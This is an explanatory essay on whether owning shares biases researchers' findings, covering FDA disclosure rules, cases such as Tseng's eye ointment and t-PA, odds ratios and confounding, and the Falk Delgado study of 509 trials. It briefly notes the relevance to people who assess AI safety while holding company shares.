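# Does owning shares bias researchers' and institutions' conclusions? The evidence from medicine and its bearing on AI safety

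## What equity ownership is and how a biased conclusion is detected

Researchers sometimes own part of the company whose product they study. This ownership, called an equity interest, ties their wealth to the company's value, so they might report more favourable findings than they otherwise would. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from medicine, where regulators and journals ask researchers to declare their holdings. The same concern applies to someone who assesses the safety of an AI system and owns shares in the company that built it.

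Suppose a small company makes an implant that stimulates nerves to relieve chronic back pain. It has little cash, so it pays the surgeon who runs its clinical trial partly in share options. This arrangement is realistic, since MD+DI, a device-industry trade magazine, describes stock or options as the most common of the subtler ways to make an investigator's pay depend on the outcome, especially at smaller companies. After the trial, the surgeon writes that the implant works. The question is whether she would have written the same if she had owned nothing.

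A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and its holder gains when its price rises. A share option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. If the surgeon's options let her buy at $10 and the shares trade at $25 after the trial, each option is worth $15 to her. If the shares trade at $8, she lets the options lapse and they are worth nothing. A founder's stake is the block of shares that someone receives for starting the company, usually for very little money and long before outsiders can buy in.

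### Which ties pay more for a good result

Equity differs from most other money that passes between companies and researchers because the holder's gain depends on what the study finds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and devices can be sold, makes a similar distinction. eCFR's *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998), the online text of the FDA's rule, covers "compensation that could be higher for a favorable outcome than for an unfavorable outcome", and its examples include equity and royalties.

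A royalty is a payment, often to the inventor, that rises with sales of a product. It meets the test because a product that fails its trial will sell little. A patent on the product gives its owner a similar interest. Royalties come from one product and arrive only as it sells, whereas a share price reflects everything the company does and can move on the day the company announces the trial.

A fixed fee, say $5,000 for a lecture or a day of advice, stays the same whatever the study finds. The same is true of a salary itself, although an employee may fear for her job after a failed trial and may also hold shares. Sponsorship means that the company pays for the study, whoever carries it out. All three still create an incentive, since a company can stop inviting, employing or funding people who bring it bad news, but the gain from a favorable result is indirect and not promised. Parks and Disis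 (2004), in *Conflicts of interest in translational research*, considered consulting income much easier to manage in cash than in equity, because equity creates a long-term interest and may imply influence over the company's management.

The value of a finding to a shareholder varies widely. Singh, Rocafort and colleagues (2022), in *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes*, collected 13,807 outcomes of company-sponsored trials from 2000 to 2020. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's price movement that general market factors do not explain. On the day an outcome was first published, the sponsor's shares gained 0.46% on average if the trial had met its main goals and lost 1.97% if it had missed them. The FDA requires disclosure of shareholdings above $50,000 in a listed company. For a holding of $50,000, the difference between the two results is about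 $1,200, which is a weak incentive.

With other features of the trial held constant, the shares of early-stage biotechnology companies moved 8.32 percentage points more on the day than those of large pharmaceutical companies. Moderna's shares rose 35% in one day in May 2020 on interim results from an early trial of its Covid-19 vaccine. These data cover only listed companies, and the surgeon's company is unlisted. Parks and Disis note that start-ups often depend heavily on a favourable outcome from one project. The FDA's rule in the eCFR sets no minimum for equity in unlisted companies.

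The surgeon had a conflict of interest from the day she accepted the options, before she had treated any patients. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines the term as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or promotion, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as valid research. By this definition, her options create a conflict even if they never influence her, so they aren't evidence that she biased her conclusions. The same is true of an institution, such as a university with shares in a company that grew out of its research.

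Asking her wouldn't help much either. The committee thought that someone's motives usually can't be established, because research involves too many small judgements for anyone to review in practice. It added that people may not know they are being influenced. Anyone who wants to detect bias therefore has to look at what researchers publish.

### Results, conclusions and the points where bias enters

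A study's result is what the data show, and its conclusion is how the researchers interpret that result. Suppose that pain fell by 2.0 points on a ten-point scale with an implant for back pain and by 1.6 points with an inactive copy, a difference small enough for chance to explain. A paper reporting those numbers could conclude that "the implant did not clearly outperform an inactive device" or that "the implant is a promising treatment for back pain."

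Before she writes anything, though, the surgeon makes choices that affect the numbers themselves. She can compare the implant with no treatment, which is easy to beat, or with good physiotherapy. She can enrol the patients who seem most likely to respond. She also chooses the outcome, and the implant may look better if she measures pain after six weeks than if she measures return to work after a year. During the trial she decides whether to attribute an infection to the implant. In the analysis she can leave out the patients who gave up on it. According to the National Academies committee, a lead investigator has considerable and often hidden discretion over eligibility, endpoints, adverse events, statistical analysis and reporting.

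She may also decide not to publish. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guideline on what a trial's plan should contain, cites a sample of 326 trials approved in 2012, of which 70 were still unpublished ten years later. It attributes missing publications mainly to investigators and sponsors who do not submit negative or null results, rather than to journals that reject them.

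Some trial designs make it harder for a financial interest to bias the results. When the FDA weighs an investigator's financial interest, it considers whether the trial used blinding (keeping patients or assessors from knowing who received the real treatment), objective endpoints, measurement by someone other than the investigator, or several investigators, most of whom had nothing to disclose. Objective endpoints help because a count of deaths is harder to bias than patients' reports of back pain.

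Whether an outsider can detect bias depends on where it entered the research. If the wording is slanted, anyone can look for the bias by comparing the published paper's conclusion with its results. That comparison doesn't reveal a weak comparator, because the result is favourable and the conclusion matches it. If a trial was never published, outsiders may have no results or conclusion to check.

Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007), in *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses*, compared results with conclusions in 124 meta-analyses, which pool data from earlier studies, of drugs for high blood pressure. They coded a result as favourable only if it statistically favoured the drug, and a conclusion as favourable if the meta-analysis's authors favoured the drug. Of the 49 meta-analyses with financial ties to a single drug company, 27 had favourable results and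 45 had favourable conclusions, so at least 18 endorsed a drug on data that did not clearly support it. Results and conclusions agreed closely in meta-analyses with ties to non-profit bodies.

The ties in this study were a mixture of research funding, authors' affiliations, company-sponsored journal supplements and the first author's earlier disclosures, so the figures cannot separate share ownership from other company money. The coding is also open to question. One researcher who knew about the ties coded every paper, and a colleague who did not know about them checked 24. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.74 on results and only 0.60 on conclusions. A reader's response on the BMJ's website, *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), objected that coding a conclusion as favourable is subjective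 and that the researchers had predicted the answer in advance.

That objection has some force, since the groups differed on conclusions, where coding relied most on judgment, but not on results. A BMJ editorial, *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, acknowledged that the coding was unblinded but still judged the key findings likely to be robust. It would take a lot of miscoding to produce 18 discrepancies in 49 papers.

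*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found a similar pattern in reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Fifteen of the reviews had unfavourable results. Seven of these had authors with financial conflicts, and five of the seven still reached favourable conclusions. None of the eight reviews whose authors had no conflicts did so. Industry had sponsored none of the five reviews with favourable conclusions, and competitors of the sweetener makers had funded the other two of the seven. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that an author's own ties can matter where the study has no sponsor.

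### Odds ratios

To look beyond single papers, researchers compare how often two groups of studies report favourable findings. Suppose 80 of 100 studies by shareholders report favourable findings, against 60 of 100 studies by people without shares. The obvious comparison is the ratio of the two rates, but many papers instead report an odds ratio, which is one group's odds divided by the other's. The odds of a favourable finding are the number of studies that report one divided by the number that do not.

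- Ratio of rates: 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.33
- Odds ratio: (80 ÷ 20) ÷ (60 ÷ 40) = 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67

Both figures are correct, and a value of 1 means no difference in either. Shareholders in this example report favourable findings only a third more often, so it is a mistake to read 2.67 as "nearly three times as likely".

The two measures are almost equal when the event is rare. For example, 8 in 1,000 against 6 in 1,000 gives an odds ratio of 1.34 and a ratio of rates of 1.33. The difference grows as the event becomes more common, and Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, warn of substantial overestimation once it occurs in more than 10% of cases. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives a real example close to the invented one, in which a subsidy for malaria tests had an odds ratio of 2.7 and a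 ratio of rates of 1.45.

Far more than 10% of findings are favourable, so the warning applies throughout this subject. Yank and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 4.09 for favourable conclusions. In the group with ties to one company, 45 of 49 conclusions were favourable, which with that odds ratio implies 55 of 75 in the other group. The rates were therefore about 92% and 73%, a ratio of only 1.25. The odds ratio was also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance alone might have moved it, ran from 1.30 to 12.83.

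### Confounding and adjustment

An odds ratio above 1 shows that shareholding and favourable findings tend to occur together. A third factor may produce that link, which statisticians call confounding. Company funding is an obvious candidate, because company-funded studies reach favourable conclusions more often than others, and companies may well fund researchers who own their shares. In the 200 invented studies below, owning shares has no effect on the conclusions.

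| Invented studies | Shareholders: favourable findings | Others: favourable findings |
|---|---|---|
| Company-funded | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Not company-funded | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All studies | 72 of 100 (72%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

The bottom row alone gives an odds ratio of 2.79, which would suggest that the shareholders were biased. But in each of the upper rows, the odds are the same for both groups. The whole difference arises because 80 of the shareholders' studies had company funding and only 20 of the others did. Adjusting for funding means comparing the groups within each upper row and then combining the results, which here gives an adjusted odds ratio of 1. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, does this for several factors at once. It produces odds ratios, which is one reason they are so common in this literature. *A simple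 method for estimating relative risk using logistic regression* warns that adjusted odds ratios also mislead when the outcome is common.

Adjustment can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study of 190 randomised trials in which the odds ratio for a positive outcome was 3.23 where authors had a financial tie of any kind, and 3.57 after adjustment for the source of funding. Yank and colleagues' odds ratio rose from 4.09 to 5.11 when they adjusted for the quality of the meta-analyses. Such increases may mean little, because an odds ratio tends to move away from 1 whenever the analyst adjusts for a strong predictor of the outcome, even one that causes no confounding.

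An analyst can also adjust for too much. If the surgeon's options lead her to choose a weak comparator, and the analyst then compares her trial only with others that used the same comparator, the adjustment removes part of the influence the analyst is trying to measure. More often, the analyst lacks a measurement needed for the adjustment. The published paper reports funding, which is easy to hold constant, but not how promising the implant looked before the trial began, and a promising implant could both attract shareholders and produce good results.

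## The rival explanations for favourable findings by shareholders

If shareholders do report favourable findings more often than other researchers, there are at least four possible explanations. Owning shares may bias a researcher's judgement. The company may be responsible instead, because it often pays for its shareholders' studies. Shareholders may have chosen better products in the first place. Or many of them may be inventors, who would want their invention to succeed even if they owned no shares. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008), in *Industry-sponsored research*, gave a similar list for financial conflicts of interest in general: biased study design, companies' suppression of negative results, companies' preference for funding projects likely to succeed, and biased interpretation by researchers.

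Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they need different remedies. If the surgeon's shares bias her judgement, she should sell them before the trial. Selling would achieve nothing if the company controls the results, and little if she is devoted to an implant she invented. If she simply picked a good implant, there is no bias to remedy.

### Ownership biases judgement

People who hold this view start with the payoff. Suppose the surgeon owns 0.5% of a company worth $40 million, a stake worth $200,000. A successful trial would double the company's value, while a failed one would cut it to $10 million. A colleague at another hospital runs the same trial for a fixed fee of $20,000.

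| | Trial succeeds | Trial fails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% stake | $400,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Fixed fee | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

Even a slight influence on the result is worth a lot to her. If reading unclear cases generously raised the chance of success by ten percentage points, she would gain $35,000 on average, more than her colleague's whole fee.

Real stakes can be larger. According to KFF Health News' *Surgeons Cash In on Stakes in Private Medical Device Companies*, surgeons' holdings in private device companies were worth more than $300 million at the end of 2019. Most of these surgeons used the devices rather than testing them, but one case resembles the invented one. New Jersey's attorney general said an investment firm behind Spine Solutions had offered shares and options to the researchers testing the company's spinal implant. Synthes, a larger device maker,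 bought Spine Solutions for $350 million in 2003, three years before the FDA approved the implant. At that price, a 0.5% stake would have been worth $1.75 million. Synthes settled the state's investigation in 2009 by agreeing to disclose its payments to physician researchers.

A payoff can affect the findings only if the researcher can influence them, and the surgeon has plenty of room to do so, even if she is honest. Suppose a patient tells her that his back is "maybe a bit better". She has to turn this into a pain score, and she may sincerely believe he has improved when a colleague would think he was just being polite. Topol, Armstrong and colleagues (1992), in *Confronting the Issues of Patient Safety and Investigator Conflict of Interest*, warned that a conflict of interest might affect an investigator's objectivity "subtly or even subconsciously".

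Outside review does little about surgeons scoring their patients' pain too generously, because reviewers don't observe the scoring and can't tell a generous score from an accurate one on paper.

### The eye ointment and the heart-attack drug

Critics of researchers' financial ties often cite the case of Scheffer Tseng. In the mid-1980s he was a research fellow in ophthalmology at the Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary, a hospital affiliated with Harvard. He reported in 1985 that a vitamin A ointment relieved chronic dry eye, and he helped start a company, Spectra Pharmaceutical Services, to sell it.

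According to *Eye Researcher Takes Leave* (Masters, 1988), a report in Harvard's student newspaper, the Boston Globe alleged in October 1988 that Tseng had given the ointment to nearly 300 patients before regulators had approved it for human use, and that he and his family had made more than $1 million from Spectra shares. The Globe also alleged that he had tested the drug on a hundred more people than he had permission for (quoted in Krimsky, 2018).

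Tseng's supervisor, Kenneth Kenyon, held shares too. The Harvard Crimson's editorial *Interesting Conflicts* (1988) put Kenyon's holding at $340,000 and Tseng's at $3.4 million. It quoted the dean of Harvard Medical School, who thought the research "was run without sufficient safeguards to protect against potential bias". Harvard's president told Masters that the school had not known about Tseng's financial interest because nobody had followed its reporting rules. Later research found the ointment no better than a placebo, according to Reason magazine's *Ties That Bind*, which is otherwise sceptical of the campaign against industry ties.

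The case is weaker evidence than it looks. Murray reported in *State Clears Prof Of Ethics Charges* that the Massachusetts medical board later dismissed all charges against both men, so it is wrong to cite the case as proven misconduct. Murray also named Spectra as the study's sponsor, so Tseng was a founder, a shareholder and an investigator in a sponsored study. He had also already staked his scientific reputation on the drug. Any of the four explanations, or chance, could account for his favourable findings.

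The other early case concerns t-PA, a drug that dissolves the blood clots that often cause heart attacks. Genentech, a biotechnology company, made t-PA, which cost about ten times as much as streptokinase, an older clot-dissolving drug. In this case a public agency, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was running trials of the drug. In the late 1980s a congressional subcommittee alleged that two members of the NIH committee overseeing the trials held Genentech shares and options, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet.

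Victor Marder, a haematologist who had sat on the board that monitored the trials' data, told the subcommittee that "even if someone were biased the data could not be changed". Even when the data are secure, a shareholder can still choose a weak comparator or overstate what the data mean. Marder also thought that advice on the trials could come from people with no connection to them.

The shareholders had money at stake. *Wall Street acts on N.Z. drug study*, a 1989 newspaper report on Papers Past, described how Genentech's shares tumbled after New Zealand researchers compared t-PA unfavourably with streptokinase. But according to Bain's *Takeover Is Rx For tPA Blues At Genentech*, the price hardly moved when a massive Italian study found t-PA no more effective than streptokinase. Analysts attributed this to a takeover deal with the drug company Roche.

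Several groups of heart researchers then decided to bar their own members from holding shares. One group was testing whether drugs could limit the narrowing of veins grafted onto the heart in bypass operations. Pink Sheet's *Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines Established in NHLBI Trial* reported that the group's members agreed, before enrolling any patients, not to buy, sell or hold shares or options in the companies supplying the drugs. They said they wanted to remove "any suggestion" that personal financial interests influenced the research, but they did not claim that shares had biased anyone.

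Topol and colleagues set the strictest rules for GUSTO, a trial they led comparing t-PA with streptokinase in a planned 41,600 heart-attack patients. They barred investigators and their families from holding equity in any of the five corporate sponsors, including Genentech, and the principal investigator at each hospital had to confirm this in writing. The steering committee also banned lecture fees, consulting payments and travel money from the sponsors until a year after publication, because it feared such ties might "delicately affect the tone or interpretation of a lecture".

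In GUSTO, 94 of every 100 patients survived with t-PA and 93 with streptokinase, BioWorld reported. Genentech's shares rose by $4.75 in a day to $37.50, according to BioWorld's *Genentech Celebrates With GUSTO*, a gain of about 15%. The GUSTO researchers had agreed to hold no shares, so their favourable result makes it harder to argue that only shareholders could have believed in the drug. It doesn't settle the matter, since Genentech was one of the sponsors and the investigators gave t-PA on a newer, faster schedule. The importance of a one-point difference was also open to dispute. In 1994 a leading medical journal described t-PA as only slightly more effective than its far cheaper rival and advised limited use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genentech Stock Falls After Journal Questions Drug's Value*.

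If ownership biases judgement, shareholders should report more favourable findings than non-shareholders whose studies have the same funding, and the gap should grow with the size of the stake. The gap should also be wider for pain scores than for deaths, where the researcher has less discretion. Researchers who own shares in a competitor should judge the product less favourably, as should a researcher who sells her shares in the product's maker.

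### The company produces the favourable findings

A company backed Tseng's study, and that backing may have mattered more than his shares in the company. In *The ties that bind*, Lundh and Bero (2017) described substantial evidence that publications from company-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor's product. Studies of trial authors' personal ties to companies had produced conflicting results. Lundh and Bero argued that this was partly due to confounding, because companies often also fund the trials of researchers who have such ties.

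On this view, a sponsor can get favourable findings without a biased investigator. It can choose the comparator and the outcome before it hires anyone, then keep the data and have its own statisticians analyse them. Many authors who hold shares are also the sponsor's employees, since small companies often pay staff partly in shares. An employee's favourable findings may therefore reflect what her managers wanted rather than any influence from her shares.

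A sponsor can also stop a paper from being published. Reason describes the case of Betty Dong, a researcher in San Francisco who took $250,000 from Boots, a British drug company, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions. She found no difference between them. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent, and Boots threatened to sue when she tried. The company feared that her results would disrupt its sale for $1.4 billion. A medical journal published the study after The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute.

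The company's control of publication kept Dong's unfavourable conclusion from readers. Withholding results in this way can greatly change the published record even if every investigator is honest. Suppose companies sponsor 100 trials, of which 50 have favourable findings, and leave half of the other 50 unpublished. Public agencies fund another 100 trials with the same results and publish all of them. Two-thirds of the published company trials would then be favourable, compared with half of the public ones.

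| Invented trials | Favourable, published | Unfavourable, published | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| Publicly funded | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The odds of a favourable finding are twice as high in company-funded trials as in other trials. If all the shareholders worked on company-funded trials and nobody else did, comparing shareholders with other researchers would also give an odds ratio of 2, even if owning shares had not biased their findings.

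Reason magazine draws a different lesson from Dong's case. It argues that suppression costs a company more than it saves, because Boots later agreed to pay up to $135 million to patients and $42 million to American states. The risk of such payments may deter companies from suing researchers, but it wouldn't deter them from shelving a trial that nobody outside the company knows about.

People who blame sponsors for favourable findings tend to want limits on what the company controls. Parks and Disis mostly defend industry ties, but they too argue that no contract should let a sponsor control publication. The GUSTO organisers went further and kept the sponsors away from the data unless a safety problem required a change to the trial. The committee that monitored patients' safety saw the treatments only as letters, which could change from one meeting to the next. The steering committee, rather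 than the sponsors, was to analyse the final results.

The same pattern appears in work that needs no trial and little money, which is a difficulty for this explanation. Lundh and Bero noted that authors' personal ties, including shares, are associated with favourable conclusions in reviews, editorials and letters. A company has no patient data to withhold from someone writing an editorial, although it may have encouraged her to write it.

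If sponsorship alone explains shareholders' favourable findings, their findings should be no more favourable than other researchers' when the funding is the same. This should hold both in trials that a company pays for and controls and in publicly funded trials.

### Owners chose better products

Kade Huntsman, a spinal surgeon in Utah, tried a Titan Spine implant in 2014 and was so impressed that he became one of its heaviest users. He then agreed to help the company develop another implant. According to KFF Health News, he said in a lawsuit that he had been "certain it would be groundbreaking" and so took a share of the company instead of a salary.

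By this account, Huntsman thought well of the company's products before he had a stake in it, and the same may be true of many shareholders. A scientist usually founds a company because her early experiments went well, and an investor usually buys into one that looks promising. If they are right more often than chance, their companies' products will do better in fair tests.

The size of this effect depends on how much better shareholders are at choosing products that work. Suppose that 70% of owners' products work, compared with 50% of those tested by other researchers. Suppose also that all the trials are unbiased and have 80% power, meaning that a product that works has an 80% chance of producing a favourable finding. A product that doesn't work has a 5% chance of producing one by luck.

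| Per 100 trials | Owners | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Products that work | 70 | 50 |
| Favourable findings from products that work | 56 | 40 |
| Favourable findings from useless products | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| All favourable findings | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Even without bias, the odds ratio is (57.5 ÷ 42.5) ÷ (42.5 ÷ 57.5), or about 1.8. If owners' knowledge of their product lets them run better trials, with 90% power instead of the 80% the others have, their favourable findings rise to 64.5 in 100 and the odds ratio to about 2.5.

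Parks and Disis make the case for expertise, suggesting that the inventor of a new biological therapy may be the best person to bring it to patients. They think a gap between the scientist who develops a drug and the doctor who tests it may be one reason many new drugs fail in their first human trials. They call outright bans on financial interests "blunt tools" and prefer to give the sensitive jobs, such as recruiting patients and analysing data, to colleagues with no financial interest.

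Other defenders object to the suspicion itself. John Steinmann, a surgeon who founded an implant company, told KFF Health News that he and his fellow investors had put in millions of dollars and worked for years: "We earned every dollar that we made." The Los Angeles Times' *NIH to Draft Researchers’ Code of Ethics* reported that in 1989 the NIH had no rule on the company ties of the outside researchers it funded. The agency's draft guidelines that year would have barred them from holding such equity, and researchers rejected the draft as draconian. The Scientist's *Government Briefs* reported that David Korn, the dean of Stanford's medical school, drew the loudest applause at an NIH forum on the subject when he disputed a congressional staffer's view on whether shares and fees might affect a scientist's interpretation.

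Reason also argues that researchers carry out thousands of clinical trials every year, yet critics keep returning to the same few scandals. This is a fair objection to anyone who argues from the scandals alone, but the number of scandals is a poor guide to how common slight bias is. People hear about a case only when a journalist, a colleague or a congressional committee finds something to expose, and a surgeon who scores pain a little generously leaves no evidence for them to find.

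The assumption that owners choose better products is also questionable. Founders may be more confident than other people without being better judges. Parks and Disis cite evidence that technologies licensed to companies founded by their academic inventors generally do worse than those licensed to companies with other founders. That evidence concerns commercial success rather than success in trials, but it doesn't support the idea that inventors who become owners hold unusually good products.

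Not every shareholder chose to invest. KFF Health News found that more than 100 device companies had granted shares to surgeons who put in $100 or less. Nine surgeons paid $1 each for shares in Arthrosurface, an implant maker, and their stakes were later worth between $12,600 and $151,200. Accepting shares as a bonus shows much less faith in a product than spending one's savings on them. The company may still have chosen the recipient because she already liked the product, so grants weaken the selection argument but do not refute it.

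A change in behaviour after people acquired a stake would be stronger evidence that ownership influences them. In a lawsuit against Reliance Medical Systems, another implant company, the US government alleged that 25 of its 35 physician investors had increased their rate of complex spinal operations. Reliance denied breaking the law. The allegation also concerns surgeons' choice of operations, and money may influence that choice without influencing how they score a trial.

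Selection and bias can produce the same share of favourable findings, so somebody else has to repeat the studies to separate them. Suppose owners' products are no better than other people's, so only 50% work, but biased owners report favourable findings for 35% of the useless ones. They too would have 57.5 favourable findings in 100. Independent researchers then repeat all the favourable studies, with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive.

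- If owners chose better products: (56 × 0.80) + (1.5 × 0.05) = 44.9 of the 57.5 findings hold up, or 78%.
- If owners were biased: (40 × 0.80) + (17.5 × 0.05) = 32.9 of the 57.5 findings hold up, or 57%.

If the selection view is right, independent researchers should confirm shareholders' favourable findings at least as often as other people's. The link between owning shares and reporting favourable findings should be stronger among founders and people who bought their shares than among people who received them as pay. That link should also shrink when researchers compare products that looked equally promising before anyone invested.

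### Inventors are committed to their ideas

Suppose the surgeon invented the implant, has worked on it for ten years, and gives all her shares to charity the day before the trial. She would still want the implant to work, because her reputation, her next grant and her opinion of her own judgement depend on it. Researchers call this commitment allegiance, and it can bias her in all the ways money can. For example, she may score a patient's pain too favourably because she is sure the implant helps.

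Parks and Disis object that banning financial interests may leave in place "any number of other equally biasing interests". This is a reason not to rely on divestment alone, but it doesn't show that shares are harmless, because an inventor with shares has both financial and non-financial reasons to favour a positive finding.

Tseng's case shows how hard it is to separate the influence of money from that of pride. Tseng and his supervisor, Kenyon, had both studied under A. Edward Maumenee, an ophthalmologist at Johns Hopkins who later became Spectra's chairman and largest shareholder. According to Masters, Kenyon, Maumenee and Maumenee's wife helped Tseng write an article promoting the ointment in Scientific American. Tseng, Kenyon and Maumenee had all publicly supported the ointment and owned shares in it, so either motive could have led them to judge it too kindly.

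The ideal comparison would include inventors with no financial interest and shareholders who had no part in the invention. If allegiance matters and money doesn't, the inventors' findings should be too favourable and the shareholders' findings should be no different from anyone else's. But in medicine, inventors without any financial interest are hard to find, because when a university patents a discovery and licenses it to a company, the inventor usually receives part of the revenue. Parks and Disis point out that this can happen even to a scientist who never sought to profit.

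Researchers who test their own programmes but own no shares in them are easier to find in fields where programmes make little money. For example, a psychologist might design a classroom programme to reduce bullying, give it away and then test it herself. If she reports a larger benefit than outsiders who test the same programme, shares can't be the reason.

Apart from allegiance, another possible reason is that she trains the teachers better than an outsider would and notices when a school skips half the lessons, so her pupils really do benefit more. This resembles the argument that inventors are the best people to test their own drugs. To distinguish the two explanations, she could train the teachers in every school while an independent team, which doesn't know which schools used the programme, counts the bullying incidents. Her larger benefit should remain if it came from better training,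 and shrink or disappear if it came from generous measurement.

If the allegiance view is right, developers should report better results than outsiders even where no one owns shares, and the gap should persist after an inventor sells her stake. An investor who had no part in creating the product should judge it much as a stranger would. Researchers committed to a rival method should be unusually hard on the product, whether or not they own shares.

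## Separating share ownership from company funding in published studies

Only a handful of studies let us compare shareholders with other researchers whose work has the same funding. To judge what these studies add, it helps to know how well company funding predicts a favourable finding when researchers' own finances are ignored.

### How well sponsorship predicts a favourable finding

*Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross, 2003) pooled eight articles covering 1,140 studies. The odds of a pro-industry conclusion were 3.60 times as high in industry-sponsored studies as in independent ones (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91). If half of the independent studies reached such conclusions, that odds ratio would mean 78% of the sponsored studies did, about one and a half times the rate.

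The standard estimate now comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. These figures are ratios of rates, not odds ratios. The reviewers graded the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

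They also looked for weaker methods in the sponsored studies and mostly didn't find them. Sponsored studies concealed treatment assignments and followed up patients about as well as the others, and were more often satisfactorily blinded. The usual checklists for judging a trial's quality don't detect whatever makes the sponsored studies' results more favourable.

Newer studies also link company funding to favourable results. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022), 85% of industry-funded trials met their main goal, against 67% of the others, again a ratio of 1.27. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 heavily cited trials. Of the 409 with any company funding, 89% reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. The share was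 92% for trials funded entirely by companies and 80% for those with shared funding.

The largest recent estimate comes from nutrition. In *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026) coded the conclusions of 500 studies of meat and health and reported that studies with industry ties were "16 times more likely" to favour meat. That figure is an odds ratio (16.4). The underlying counts imply that about 54 of the 78 studies with ties (69%) favoured meat, compared with about 51 of the other 422 (12%), which makes studies with ties nearly six times as likely to do so.

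Most of the industry money in those studies came from trade bodies such as the American Beef Checkoff programme, which have no shares, and direct funding from meat companies was rare. A strong link between industry ties and favourable conclusions can therefore arise without share ownership. To show that owning shares has its own effect, a study has to find that shareholders reach different conclusions from other researchers who take the same company's money.

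The results of company-funded trials also differ depending on which company paid. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007) examined trials that compared one statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another. Among the industry-sponsored trials, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times higher when its maker had paid, though the interval was wide, from 4 to 93.

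### Shareholding authors in 509 trials

The most direct evidence on shares comes from *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017). It covers 509 randomised trials that three leading medical journals published between January 2013 and September 2015. Each trial had a yes-or-no main outcome, such as whether a patient survived or whether they had a heart attack.

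The two researchers coded a trial as favourable if its main outcome statistically favoured the treatment under test. One coded the outcomes before looking at funding or financial ties, then recorded the ties without seeing the outcomes. The other checked the data. Because they coded results rather than conclusions, slanted wording can't explain their findings.

In 81 trials, at least one author declared shares in the company that funded the work. Of these, 61 (75%) were favourable, compared with 172 of the other 428 (40%), a raw odds ratio of 4.54. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado then adjusted for funding and the other kinds of tie together.

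| Feature of the trial | Raw odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| An author owns shares in the funder | 4.54 | 3.53 (1.59 to 7.86) |
| An author works for the funder | 2.86 | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.96) |
| An author received a grant | 2.05 | 1.35 (0.74 to 2.45) |
| An author received personal fees | 1.85 | 0.89 (0.48 to 1.64) |
| Companies alone paid for the trial | 2.74 | 1.02 (0.57 to 1.82) |

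Shares were the only factor that still predicted a favourable result after adjustment. This is unlikely to be due to chance. The confidence interval for shares corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. The adjusted model included eight kinds of tie, and the probability that at least one would reach that level by chance is under 2%.

Company funding (bottom row) had a raw odds ratio of 2.74, in line with decades of research on sponsorship, but the link disappeared after adjustment. On these figures, much of the apparent influence of sponsorship comes from trials with a shareholder among their authors.

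### The comparison within company-funded trials

A regression with this many overlapping factors is hard for outsiders to check, but they can make a simpler comparison using the published counts. Companies were the only funders of 148 of the trials, and 74 of those had an author who owned shares. Comparing these 74 with the other 74 holds the type of funding constant without any modelling.

The paper reports favourable results in 93 of the 148 trials but doesn't divide them by shareholding. It also reports favourable results in 61 of the 81 trials with a shareholder. Seven of those 81 are not among the 148 because they had mixed funding from companies and non-profit bodies, so the only unknown is how many of the seven were favourable.

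| Favourable results among the seven mixed-funding trials | Company-funded, with a shareholder | Company-funded, no shareholder | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 54 of 74 (73%) | 39 of 74 (53%) | 2.4 |
| None | 61 of 74 (82%) | 32 of 74 (43%) | 6.2 |

The true figure must lie between these limits. If the seven trials were favourable at about the same rate as mixed-funding trials in general (40%), it would be close to 4. Even the lowest possible value, 2.4, has a confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 4.8, which excludes 1. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado published their trial-by-trial data as a supplementary file, so anyone with the file can calculate the exact figure.

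The same counts help explain why company funding was no longer linked to favourable results. Company-funded trials without a shareholder had favourable results 43% to 53% of the time, not far above the 38% for trials with only non-profit funding.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the view that sponsorship explains everything. But companies that provide the same funding can have different amounts of control over a trial. One company may give the money to a university and wait for the results, while another designs the trial, keeps the data and lists its own staff as authors. Shareholders may be more common in trials of the second kind.

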